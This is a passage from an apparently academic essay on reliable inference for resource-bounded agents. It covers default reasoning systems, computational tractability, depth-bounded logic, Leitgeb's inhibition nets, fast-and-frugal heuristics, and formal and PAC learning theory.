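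Lehmann and Magidor also gave a method for rational closure, which yields the same conclusions as System Z. To check "if A, then normally B", we proceed as follows:

1. Treat the accepted defaults as exceptionless and test whether they rule out A.
2. If they do, keep only the defaults whose "if" parts they also rule out, and test A again. Repeat until the remaining defaults allow A or there is nothing more to remove.
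3. Accept the new default if the remaining defaults rule out "A and not B".

The defaults "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" together rule out penguins but not birds, so we remove "birds fly". The other two defaults allow penguins but rule out flying penguins, so we accept that penguins normally do not fly.

With n defaults there are at most about n rounds, and each round needs at most n + 1 tests. An agent with 100 defaults needs roughly 10,000 tests at worst. If it sorts the defaults into layers in advance, each question takes only about 100 tests. Each test is an ordinary problem in propositional logic, which may be slow to solve. But if all the defaults are in Horn form, each test takes polynomial time, and so does the whole method. The same restriction makes System P tractable.

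System Z thus provides much more power than System P with only modestly more tests. But Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, found that the more sophisticated systems that repair System Z's treatment of exceptional classes remain intractable even when every default has the Horn form.

Repairing System Z with lexicographic inference can take a lot of computation. Lexicographic inference counts violated defaults, so an agent may have to compare many combinations of violations to find the smallest. In *New Tractable Cases in Default Reasoning from Conditional Knowledge Bases*, Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that lexicographic inference is tractable for a narrower class of Horn defaults, which they call feedback-free. They also extended the tractability results for Systems P and Z to a broader class that allows some use of "or". An agent that uses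 lexicographic inference to conclude that penguins have wings may therefore have to accept tighter limits on what it can express than one that uses System Z.

### Default logic and Bayesian networks

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, uses rules such as "if it is a bird, and nothing you believe conflicts with its flying, conclude that it flies". The rule must be compatible with everything the agent ends up believing, including conclusions it hasn't yet drawn. When rules conflict, the agent can arrive at different sets of beliefs depending on which rule it applies.

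In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not. For someone who is both, default logic allows one set of beliefs in which the person is a pacifist and another in which they are not. System Z draws neither conclusion. With 20 independent conflicts of this kind, default logic allows about a million sets of beliefs.

Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, under the usual assumptions, checking whether a conclusion belongs to all of these sets, or to at least one, is harder than deciding questions in propositional logic. Even an agent that could answer any such question in one step would, as far as anyone knows, need exponential time in the worst case. But the difficulty comes from the interaction of many rules, and there are few sets to consider when few rules conflict.

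A Bayesian network represents probabilities instead of default rules. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to each one that directly depends on it, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. An agent could use one to calculate the probability that a duck can fly, given that it is on the pond and did not move when the dog barked. Sixty yes-or-no variables have 2⁶⁰ combinations of values, so adding up the probabilities one combination at a time would take as long as going through the truth table.

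Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities exactly in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a row of a truth table that makes a given set of premises true. Again, this applies to the hardest network of each size. A method developed by Judea Pearl is fast when there is never more than one path between two variables, and other methods work well on networks with only a few small loops. An agent can therefore reason quickly with probabilities in some networks, but probably not in every network we might give it.

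### Restricting the language

The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued in the 1980s that an agent must give up some expressive power to infer quickly. One of their examples uses a small language for describing classes, such as "people whose children are all doctors". A computer can check whether one description in this language covers another in time roughly proportional to the square of the descriptions' length. Levesque and Brachman then added a construction that narrows a relation, as in "people whose adult children are all doctors", and the problem became at least as hard as checking inferences in propositional logic.

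It can be hard to predict which additions will have this effect. The two descriptions look equally simple, and most English speakers would not notice that they had moved from an easy language to a hard one.

Levesque and Brachman also stressed that much of the difficulty comes from incomplete information. If a list records whether each duck on the farm can fly, an agent can look up the answer for any of them. Statements that leave possibilities open, such as "it is a duck or a swan", require the agent to reason about cases. If an agent with only simple facts and Horn rules learns that the bird behind the reeds is a duck or a swan, it cannot record this. It has to give up either power, by ignoring the information, or correctness, by guessing which bird it is.

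Lehmann and Magidor saw the limited expressiveness of their language as an advantage, because people can write defaults without being experts in the system. They admitted that useful collections of defaults would probably be very large, since they fix almost any missing or mistaken conclusion by adding another default. Even a tractable method may then be too slow, because n² is a trillion for a million defaults. They suggested organizing the defaults in advance so that an agent can skip the irrelevant ones.

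### Missing some conclusions

An agent can keep the whole language of propositional logic if it misses some of the conclusions that follow from its premises. D'Agostino's depth-bounded logics do this systematically by limiting how deeply an agent may nest suppositions.

At depth 0, the agent makes no suppositions. It may use only information that it actually holds, together with the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Suppose that a cat believes the following:

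- If the bird is a duck or a swan, it is not on the fence.
- It is a duck.
- If it is a duck and it is frightened, it is on the fence.

The cat infers "it is a duck or a swan" from "it is a duck", and from that it infers "it is not on the fence". The bird therefore can't be both a duck and frightened. Since it is a duck, it is not frightened. The argument takes several steps, but each one follows directly from beliefs the cat already has.

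Depth 0 is not enough for the next argument:

- The bird is a duck or a swan.
- If it is a duck, it can swim.
- If it is a swan, it can swim.

The cat doesn't know whether the bird is a duck or a swan, so it can't apply either rule. It has to suppose first that the bird is a duck, in which case the bird can swim, and then that the bird is not a duck, in which case it is a swan and can also swim. D'Agostino calls these suppositions virtual information, because the agent uses them without holding them. An argument that needs one supposition at a time has depth 1, and one that needs a second supposition inside the first has depth 2.

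A conclusion follows at depth k if, for some sentence A among the premises, the conclusion and their parts, it follows at depth k − 1 both when we add A to the premises and when we add "not A".

D'Agostino states that checking an inference at depth k takes time proportional to at most nᵏ⁺², where n is the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. This is because at each extra level the agent may have to try up to about n different suppositions. If we ignore constant factors and assume a billion steps a second, a problem with 1,000 symbols takes at most the following times:

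| Depth limit | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 2 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 4 | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |

For any fixed depth limit, the problem is tractable in the official sense, although inference with a limit of 4 would still be too slow for a cat. If we remove the limit, we recover all of classical propositional logic but lose the guarantee of tractability. A depth-bounded agent never draws a conclusion that is invalid in classical logic, so the limit reduces power without affecting correctness. Some of the conclusions it rules out are surprisingly simple. For example, without premises, an agent at depth 0 can't conclude that a bird either is or isn't a duck, because the proof requires a supposition.

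The limit also helps with contradictions. In classical logic, anything follows from inconsistent beliefs, even if nobody could find the inconsistency in a lifetime. At depth 0, this happens only if the agent can find the inconsistency quickly. Makinson's author, who believes every statement in her book and also that some are false, could have an inconsistency in the book that is hard to find without having to believe everything.

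The guarantee of correctness does not automatically carry over to default conditionals, because in nonmonotonic inference an agent that misses some deductions may also draw false conclusions. When we used rational closure to ask about penguins, we removed "birds fly" only after discovering that the defaults ruled penguins out. If a depth limit stopped an agent from discovering a similar exception that was harder to find, the agent would keep the general default and might apply it to the exceptional case.

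### Logical omniscience

Depth-bounded logic is partly a response to the problem of logical omniscience, which is that agents in standard epistemic logic know everything that follows from what they know. D'Agostino distinguishes two ways to avoid this. We can drop the assumption that agents know what follows from their knowledge, or we can keep it and weaken the notion of what follows. He chooses the second, so his agents know all the consequences of their knowledge up to their own depth limit.

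Giving up the assumption altogether could leave us with agents that know premises but never infer anything from them. Solaki, in *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic*, avoids this by modelling each use of a rule as a separate event. For example, an agent may know "it isn't true that it isn't raining" and "if it is raining, I need a coat", but not yet know "it is raining and I need a coat". It can infer this by applying three rules in turn, each of which adds one statement to what it knows.

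This is more realistic than depth in one respect. D'Agostino's agent draws all depth-0 conclusions at once, even those that take thousands of steps, while a person may need only a moment for a depth-1 argument. So the number of nested suppositions can't be the only measure of how hard an inference is for a person. But Solaki's model doesn't suit default inference as it stands, because whatever the agent learns is true and remains known, so the agent never has to withdraw a conclusion.

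### Accepting some errors

An agent may also save time by using a method that is sometimes wrong. For example, it can estimate a probability by generating random cases from a Bayesian network and counting how often the conclusion is true, instead of calculating the probability exactly. With 10,000 independent cases, the estimate will be within 0.01 of the true probability at least 95% of the time, no matter how many variables the network has.

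This becomes slow when the agent has unusual evidence. If the evidence occurs in one case in a million, the simplest version of the method has to generate about ten billion cases to get 10,000 useful ones. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no general method avoids this unless problems that experts believe to be hard are in fact easy. Even estimating a conditional probability to within slightly less than 0.5 is NP-hard in the worst case. An estimate that poor could be no better than always answering "one half", so tolerating errors doesn't always save time.

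It often does in favourable environments, though. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recommends quick rules of thumb suited to particular situations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, one of his rules is that if you recognize only one of two tennis players, you should expect that player to win. This takes almost no time and was right in about 70% of Wimbledon matches. If the definition set a threshold of 0.95, the inference would not count as reliable, and the agent would lose a fast and useful rule.

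The rule also fails if the recognized player gets injured during the match. An agent could watch for injuries and other reasons to ignore the rule, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this monitoring may use up much of the time the rule saved.

### Should a standard of good reasoning allow for limits?

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, noticed in 1967 that under his own theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must first calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted to allow for the time and effort that thinking takes, but suspected that this would lead to a paradox. One difficulty is that working out how long to think also takes time.

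Christopher Cherniak's best-known example in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) is a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to check that they are consistent. The truth table for these beliefs has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². Checking that many items would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia describes the items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a computer could check easily. Checking pairs would not be enough anyway, since "it is a duck", "if it is a duck, it can fly" and "it cannot fly" are inconsistent only when we take all three together.

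Under Cherniak's minimal standard, a person must remove some inconsistencies some of the time, and draw some but not necessarily all of the inferences that would be useful. He concluded that perfect consistency is the wrong standard for people because they often have better things to do than look for contradictions, and someone who did nothing else would be irrational. He also argued that there must be some standard, because without one we could never predict what anyone would do.

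The philosopher Anthony Appiah objected that this demands too little, since someone who removed a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy it. Cherniak had tried to strengthen the standard with a theory of feasible inferences, which uses facts about human memory to determine which inferences a person should be able to make. This helps, but people's abilities vary. If a conclusion is obvious to Alice but not to most people, it is unclear whether she is irrational when she misses it.

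Defenders of ideal standards often compare them to models in physics that ignore friction. Nobody can check all their beliefs, but an adult who checks more of them than a child does is closer to the ideal and reasons better. The comparison is imperfect because physicists later add friction to make their models more accurate, whereas many philosophers regard perfect consistency as the final standard.

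Much of the dispute is about whether "ought" implies "can". If a truck has pinned a man to the ground, we don't blame a passer-by for failing to lift it. Paul Thagard applied the same principle to reasoning in 1982, holding that we should not demand inferences beyond people's general psychological abilities. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee replied that some standards are beyond normal human limits. Suppose Belinda's evidence shows that her son committed a crime, but she is psychologically unable to accept it. They think believing he is guilty is still the attitude her evidence justifies.

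They seem to be right about Belinda, but her case doesn't show that we should ignore the limits of computation when we choose a definition of reliability. The inference from her evidence to her son's guilt may be highly reliable whether or not she can make it, since its success rate doesn't depend on her abilities. But how much she can learn by using the definition does depend on them. If we measure power for a particular agent, we should therefore count only the conclusions it can reach in time. By this measure, a cat hunting a bird might get more from a few Horn rules than from a far stronger system that couldn't finish its tests before the bird flew away.

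## Simplicity: what a simple agent can infer

Speed and simplicity are separate requirements. A hunting cat may be able to get its answers in time using a few Horn rules, but whatever produces those answers also has to fit in its brain.

Checking a truth table is simple but slow. An agent that goes through the rows one at a time has to remember only the premises, the conclusion and the current row. For 60 atomic sentences, a row is a string of 60 digits. The agent's instructions would fit on a page, yet it could need 36 years for one answer. A cat could notice 20 yes-or-no features of an animal and remember, for every combination, whether such an animal can fly. This cat would answer after a single look-up, but its table would have 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576.

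### Measuring an agent's complexity

The most obvious measure of complexity is the number of parts, such as the nodes and connections in a network. By this measure, the cat with the table is very complex. But the count depends on what we call a part, and a thousand identical switches may be easier to build than a hundred different devices.

We can also measure how much memory an agent needs, both permanent memory for what it knows and working memory for the inference it is making. With one bit per entry, the table takes about a million bits of permanent memory, while the cat needs only 20 bits of working memory for the features of the animal in front of it.

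A third measure, which Andrei Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest description from which someone could build the agent. If the cat's table has "yes" for every bird except penguins and "no" for everything else, one line describes it. If the entries follow no pattern, the shortest description is about as long as the table. But no general procedure can find the shortest description of every agent, so we can usually show only that an agent's complexity is at most the length of the shortest description we have found.

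In animals, the number of parts and the amount of memory determine whether a mechanism fits inside a skull, while the length of its description limits what can be innate. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, but the brain has about 86 billion neurons. Genes therefore can't specify each neuron separately, so an inference that needed such detailed wiring would have to be learned.

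### Why a definition should suit simple agents

A definition of reliable inference should cover simple agents, because animals and unreflective people make many good inferences. If a definition counted an inference as reliable only when the agent could prove something about it, it would exclude all of a cat's inferences and most of the reliable inferences that anyone makes.

Animals can also do without calculations that seem necessary. Calculating where a Frisbee will land requires knowing its speed and spin and the strength of the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how a dog can instead catch it by running so that the angle at which it sees the Frisbee stays constant. Bats, birds and dragonflies pursue prey the same way. This is good evidence that simple rules can guide behaviour, but weaker evidence about inference, because a dog following the rule needs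 no belief about where the Frisbee will land.

One objection is that the argument confuses a standard with the ability to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers, are the standard of correct arithmetic for both children and adults. Children and adults need different curricula, and nobody would teach the axioms to improve anyone's sums. But a six-year-old's inability to use the axioms doesn't make them a worse standard. On this view, a cat's limits shouldn't affect what counts as reliable inference either.

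An agent can meet a standard without knowing or applying it. A child who says that two plus three is five meets the standard of Peano's axioms without having heard of them. Simplicity requires only that a simple agent can make inferences that are in fact reliable.

I would expect most reliabilists to accept this reply, but it leaves part of the objection standing.

If cats were usually wrong about birds, we would conclude that cats infer badly, and we would not change the definition. The argument for simplicity therefore depends on evidence that simple agents succeed. Counting how often the birds fly can give us that evidence before we settle on a definition.

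### How an inhibition net works

Leitgeb's inhibition nets show how little machinery an agent needs to follow the logic of default conditionals. A net has three ingredients:

- Nodes, which are either on or off. One of them, the bias node, is always on.
- Activating connections, which run from one node to another.
- Blocking connections, which run from a node to an activating connection. They stop the signal on that connection but don't switch off the node at its end.

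The connections have no weights, and each node is either active or inactive. Leitgeb compares the nodes to neurons and the blocking connections to presynaptic inhibition, in which one neuron interrupts a signal between two others.

An inference proceeds as follows:

1. The premise switches on a certain set of nodes, the input, and keeps them on.
2. At each step, every other node comes on if an active node has an activating connection to it that no active node is blocking. Otherwise it goes off.
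3. This continues until nothing changes. The net is then in a stable state.
4. Each statement has a pattern, which is a set of nodes. The net's conclusions are the statements whose whole pattern is on in the stable state.

A net accepts the default "if A, then normally B" if the pattern for B is on in the stable state the net reaches from A alone. The default depends on the wiring of the whole net and isn't stored in any single node or connection.

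### The net for birds and penguins

Leitgeb's example has four nodes besides the bias node. Node 1 activates nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. Leitgeb's completeness proofs suggest a helpful way to read the nodes. Each one corresponds to a possible case, and switching it on rules that case out:

| Node | Case that it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not a bird, with no wings and unable to fly |
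| 2 | A penguin that has wings but cannot fly |
| 3 | A penguin that can fly but has no wings |
| 4 | An ordinary bird that has wings and can fly |

A statement's pattern is the set of cases in which it is false. The pattern is node 1 for "it is a bird", nodes 1 and 4 for "it is a penguin", nodes 1 and 2 for "it can fly", and nodes 1 and 3 for "it has wings". Joining two statements with "and" gives a pattern that contains every node in either of their patterns, because the joint statement is false whenever either statement is false.

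If the input is "it is a bird", node 1 is on. At the next step it activates nodes 2 and 3, and after that nothing changes. The patterns for "it can fly" and "it has wings" are both on, so the net concludes that the bird flies and has wings. Only case 4, the ordinary bird, remains possible.

If the input is "it is a penguin", nodes 1 and 4 are on. Node 1 activates node 3, but node 4 blocks the connection to node 2, which stays off. The stable state therefore consists of nodes 1, 3 and 4. It doesn't include the pattern for "it can fly". It does include the patterns for "it has wings" and "it cannot fly" (nodes 3 and 4 together), so the remaining case is a penguin that has wings and cannot fly.

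The second input contains everything in the first, yet the net no longer concludes that the animal can fly. This inference is nonmonotonic because of the blocking connection. In a net without blocking connections, extra input can never remove a conclusion.

### Which rules the nets obey

Some nets never settle. Suppose two nodes each receive a signal from the bias node, and each node, when on, blocks the other's signal. If both are off, both turn on. Each then blocks the other's signal, so both turn off, and this cycle can repeat forever.

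Leitgeb rules this out by considering hierarchical nets, which have no cycles. We can arrange their nodes in layers so that every influence runs from an earlier layer to a later one. The first layer depends only on the input, so it settles at once, and each later layer settles after the layers before it. Every input therefore leads to exactly one stable state, wherever the net starts.

The first main theorem links finite hierarchical nets to System CL, which contains reflexivity, left equivalence, right weakening, cut, cautious monotony and a rule called loop. Suppose wrens normally visit a garden when robins do, finches normally visit when wrens do, and robins normally visit when finches do. Loop then lets us infer that finches normally visit when robins do. Without the third default, this inference would rely on transitivity, which is unsafe.

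The theorem has two directions:

- Soundness: the defaults that such a net accepts always obey the rules of System CL.
- Completeness: for any consistent set of defaults that is closed under those rules, some such net accepts exactly that set.

Both directions assume that the language has finitely many atomic sentences and that the patterns meet some conditions. The pattern for "A and B" must combine the patterns for A and B, as above. The pattern for a contradiction must include every node, and the net must not reach that state without input. If the net treats "if A, then B" as true in every state, the pattern for A must include the pattern for B.

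The nets obey cut and cautious monotony because adding nodes that are already on to the input doesn't change a stable state. In such a state, every active node is on because of the input or an unblocked connection. An agent that adds its own conclusions to its premises therefore ends up with the same conclusions.

System P also contains the disjunction rule, so a net must meet further conditions. Some nodes may serve only as intermediaries, but the nodes that represent cases must be what Leitgeb calls antitone, meaning that switching on more of them in the input can prevent another of them from coming on but cannot cause it to come on. The pattern for "A or B" must consist of the nodes shared by the patterns for A and B, and the pattern for "not A" must consist of the representing nodes missing from the pattern for A, along with the bias node. Under these conditions, soundness and completeness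 hold for System P.

The bird net does not meet the conditions for System P, although Leitgeb states that it does, because node 1 turns on node 2. The net also violates the disjunction rule. It concludes "it is not a penguin", whose pattern is nodes 2 and 3, both from "it is a bird" and from "it is not a bird". The rule therefore requires the same conclusion from "it is a bird or it is not a bird", which is always true and so has only the bias node as its pattern. But with that input, nodes 2 and 3 stay off.

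A small change repairs the net. We start the connections to nodes 2 and 3 at the bias node instead of node 1. Node 4 still blocks the connection to node 2. The inputs "bird" and "penguin" lead to the same stable states as in the original net. Without any input, nodes 2 and 3 now become active, so the net infers that an unknown animal is not a penguin.

The completeness proof for System P generalizes this design. The bias node activates the node for every case that is not among the most normal, unless the input or the net has already ruled out all the more normal cases. In the stable state, the nodes that remain off correspond to the most normal cases in which the premise is true. The net thus implements the definition of reliability as truth in all the most normal cases, without representing normality.

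### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not guarantee that a net's defaults are true of its environment. That depends on the net's wiring. If node 4 in the original net blocked the connection to node 3 instead of the one to node 2, the net would conclude that penguins can fly but have no wings. It would still obey every rule of System CL, because the rules only require its conclusions to cohere with one another.

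Even an agent with the correctly wired net has no coherent way to represent some things, such as the duck with clipped wings on the farm pond. The duck is a bird, is not a penguin and cannot fly, but combining the patterns for these three statements gives all four nodes, which is the pattern for a contradiction.

A net for System P needs at least one separate node for every possible case. With 20 atomic sentences and every combination possible, it needs more than a million nodes, as many as the entries in the cat's table. So the theorem shows that the parts can be simple, but not that an agent needs only a few of them.

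Günther (2014), in *Logical Symbolicism vs. Dynamicist Connectionism*, describes a much smaller net than Leitgeb's, with one node each for "bird", "penguin" and "flies". The bird node activates the node for flying and the penguin node inhibits it, which is enough for the basic example. But because the net has only one node for each statement, it cannot represent "it cannot fly" or "it is a duck or a swan", both of which Leitgeb's nets can represent.

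Günther also notes that we can add a new default to a list of written rules without changing the rest, whereas a net may need rewiring throughout. But a net that already has the right wiring may reach its conclusions much faster. He leaves open whether real neural networks have the ordering of states that Leitgeb's theorems assume.

Simplicity also conflicts with correctness. All of these nets satisfy the conjunction rule, because a stable state that includes two patterns includes their combination. In the flock of 100 birds, that rule leads from two defaults with probability 0.9 to one with probability 0.8, so no net of this kind can accept exactly the defaults that meet a threshold of 0.9 for that flock.

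### Simple rules and their accuracy

Whether simple agents make accurate inferences is partly an empirical question. Much of the evidence concerns take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996. Their main example was judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using cues such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league.

Each cue has a validity. Among the pairs of cities that differ on the cue, this is the proportion in which the city that the cue favours is larger. It is therefore the conditional reliability of an inference from that cue alone. Take-the-best works as follows:

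1. Look up the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the cities differ on it, choose the one that it favours and stop.
3. If they don't, go to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with two others in 20 environments, with subjects ranging from school dropout rates to house prices. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. Multiple regression gives each cue a weight that fits the data as well as possible, then adds up the weighted cues. The researchers fitted each method to half of the objects in an environment and tested it on the other half. These are the averages:

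| Method | Cues used | Accuracy on the fitted data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data it had already seen and worst on new data. Take-the-best did best on new data while using less than a third of the cues. So an agent can sometimes make fewer mistakes by using less information. But none of the methods came near a threshold of 0.95, so the comparison doesn't show that any of them is reliable in a strict sense.

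Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain how this can happen. For numerical predictions, the average squared error has three components:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains when we average a method's predictions over many samples, and variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict. Take-the-best ignores most of the cues, which can increase its bias. But regression estimates a weight for every cue, and in a small sample these weights partly reflect chance patterns. The resulting variance can give regression a larger total error than take-the-best, even when its bias is smaller.

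This explanation fits the results for small samples. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best nearly always beat more elaborate methods of building decision trees when there were only a few cities to learn from. They add that Nick Chater and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2003 with other sophisticated methods, including a three-layer neural network.

Chater and colleagues, however, found that take-the-best did well across their tests but not noticeably better than the alternatives, so they saw no strong reason to prefer it as a model of thought. Ordinary regression is also a rather weak benchmark, since statisticians have long had methods that shrink unreliable weights. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, found that giving some information less weight worked better than ignoring it. This seems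 the most important criticism, because it suggests that ignoring cues is only a crude way to reduce variance.

Take-the-best also depends on its environment. Suppose three independent cues all distinguish between two options, and each is right 70% of the time. Take-the-best uses one of them and is right 70% of the time, while tallying follows the majority and is right 78.4% of the time. If one cue is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, take-the-best is right 90% of the time and tallying 79.2%. A simple agent therefore needs a rule that suits its environment, but it cannot use either rule to find out which kind of environment it is in.

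People do not always reason this way, even when it would save them money. In experiments by Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks (2003), participants had to pay for each cue before choosing between shares. Many kept buying cues after finding one that was enough for take-the-best to decide.

Which of the three methods is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. Take-the-best uses the fewest cues, but tallying needs the least permanent memory. With eight cues, an agent using take-the-best must remember which option each cue favours and one of 40,320 possible orders of the cues, which takes about 24 bits. An agent using tallying only has to remember which option each cue favours, which takes 8 bits, but it has to look up every cue. Regression needs eight weights, which take more than 50 bits even with only two digits each.

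These figures leave out the work of finding the order. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, so calculating the validities of all nine cues could take more than 30,000 comparisons. An agent may avoid this work if it inherits a good order or learns one from others. Otherwise it has to estimate the order from the few cases it has met, and a cat that has watched only ten birds may easily put the wrong cue first.

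## Inferences learned from data: the same criteria in learning theory

An agent may have to learn which inferences to trust from only a few observations. Learning theory studies methods that turn observations into hypotheses. For example, a method might start from a cat's record of ten birds, some flying and some not, and arrive at "birds fly". In this theory, we judge a method's reliability by how well it would do in each of the worlds the agent might be living in, including worlds where most birds can't fly.

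The four criteria for definitions of reliable inference also apply to definitions of a reliable method. Two especially influential definitions of a reliable method are convergence to the truth in the limit and probably approximately correct learning.

### Convergence to the truth in the limit

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold developed the first definition in the 1960s, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly later built a general theory of inquiry on it. A method is reliable in this sense if it eventually settles on the true hypothesis and never abandons it, whichever of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

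The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether they are all black. A bold method answers "yes" after the first black raven and keeps that answer until a raven of another colour appears. A skeptical method accepts only what the observations entail. If all ravens are black, the bold method is right from the start, and if they aren't, it corrects itself at the first exception. The skeptical method never gives an answer if all ravens are black, so it is unreliable. However, the ornithologist can't tell when the bold method has reached its final answer.

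This definition has power, since a method that is too cautious to generalize does not satisfy it. But for some questions, no method does. Gold showed this in 1967 for language learning, and his argument works equally well for birdsong. Suppose a bird may have any finite repertoire of songs or an unlimited one, and a listener tries to identify the repertoire from the songs alone. The bird repeats song 1 until the listener concludes that it knows only song 1. It then sings songs 1 and 2 until the listener concludes that it knows only those two, and so on. The listener must eventually reach each of these conclusions, or it would be wrong about a bird that had that repertoire. So a bird with an unlimited repertoire can make the listener change its mind forever.

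Convergence in the limit is a very weak form of correctness. If we replace the first million answers of any reliable method with nonsense, the method still converges, so it is still reliable. According to the encyclopedia, Wesley Salmon objected that this aim is compatible with "any crazy behaviour in the short run". It therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that will see only 200 birds in its life.

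### Green and grue emeralds

Learning theorists have answered Salmon by adding further aims. Their best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour word "grue". Here, "all emeralds are grue(100)" means that the first 99 emeralds examined are green and all later ones are blue. After 50 green emeralds, the evidence fits this hypothesis as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Goodman asked why we should expect the emeralds to stay green.

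Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, considers an inquirer who thinks that either all emeralds are green or they turn blue at some point, which could come at any time. He adds two aims to convergence:

- Speed: no other reliable method ever settles on the truth sooner without settling on it later in some other case.
- Stability: in the worst case, the method abandons a hypothesis as few times as possible.

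Five methods show how the aims work together:

| Method | Always converges? | As fast as possible? | Most changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expect the next emerald to turn blue | No | – | Unlimited |
| Say nothing until a blue emerald appears | No | – | 0 |
| Say nothing for ten emeralds, then "all green" | Yes | No | 1 |
| Start with "grue(3)", then "all green" | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Say "all green" from the start | Yes | Yes | 1 |

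Each of the last three methods switches to the correct grue hypothesis when a blue emerald appears. The method that starts with "grue(3)" is as fast as possible because no other method does better if the third emerald is blue. But if the third emerald is green, the method must give up its hypothesis and at some point adopt "all green", in case that is true. A later blue emerald can then force a second change. The same happens to any method that predicts a change to blue when all the emeralds so far have been green. Schulte and Kelly proved that only the method that adopts "all green" from the start meets all three aims.

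Goodman pointed out that a language could have "grue" as a basic word and "green" defined in terms of it. Schulte's argument is the same in either language, because it depends only on which observations rule out which hypotheses.

The argument depends on which possibilities the inquirer considers, as Schulte acknowledges. Suppose an inquirer starts from the pattern "green until emerald 99, then blue" and considers only that pattern and sequences that follow it for a while and then switch permanently to the other colour. "All green" is now the sequence that departs from the pattern at emerald 100. By the same reasoning, the best hypothesis after 50 green emeralds is grue(100). So Schulte has explained why people who take the usual possibilities seriously should expect green, but not why they should take those possibilities seriously.

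Speed and stability can also conflict. If the inquirer knows that any change to blue must come by emerald 100, it can wait until then to answer and never change its mind. A method that is as fast as possible has to guess earlier and may have to change its mind. Two such methods, one starting with "all green" and the other with "grue(100)", change their minds at most once, and neither does better by Schulte's aims.

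The encyclopedia describes a more general result that supports preferring simple hypotheses. In this result, "all green" counts as simpler than any grue hypothesis because a blue emerald can prove a grue hypothesis, whereas no number of green ones can prove "all green". Under this definition, a method that minimizes its changes of mind adopts a hypothesis only if it is the simplest one that fits the evidence. The definition applies to hypotheses, not agents, although an agent that follows the green rule also needs very little memory. The result supports starting with the simplest hypothesis because starting with a more complex one risks an extra change of mind, and it doesn't assume that the world is simple.

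None of this shows how likely an agent's current hypothesis is to be right. In *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, Michael Strevens (2009) gives the example of a traveller about to board an aircraft. He says a learning theorist can't assure the traveller that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind the aircraft's design. The theorist can say only that scientists arrived at it by a method that will eventually lead to the truth.

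### Probably approximately correct learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition in 1984 that offers a guarantee after a finite number of observations. The agent receives examples at random, each independent of the others, from the same source that will supply the cases it has to judge later. A hypothesis's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new case from that source. The method must satisfy this condition:

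With probability at least 1 − δ, the method produces a hypothesis with an error of at most ε.

"Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample. For example, a cat that happened to see only penguins would learn the wrong lesson about birds, however well it reasoned. Valiant also required the method to run in polynomial time, so tractability is part of his definition.

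How many examples does an agent need? Suppose that it considers a finite set H of hypotheses, that one of them is perfect, and that it adopts any hypothesis that fits every example. We can work out the number in four steps:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than ε. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with a probability of less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it fits all m examples with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
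3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, by the same addition of probabilities that gave Adams and Levine their bound.
4. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this probability is at most |H|e^(−εm). It is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε = δ = 0.05, an agent that considers 1,000 hypotheses needs 199 examples, and one that considers a million needs 337. The increase is only 138 examples because the number needed grows with the logarithm of |H|.

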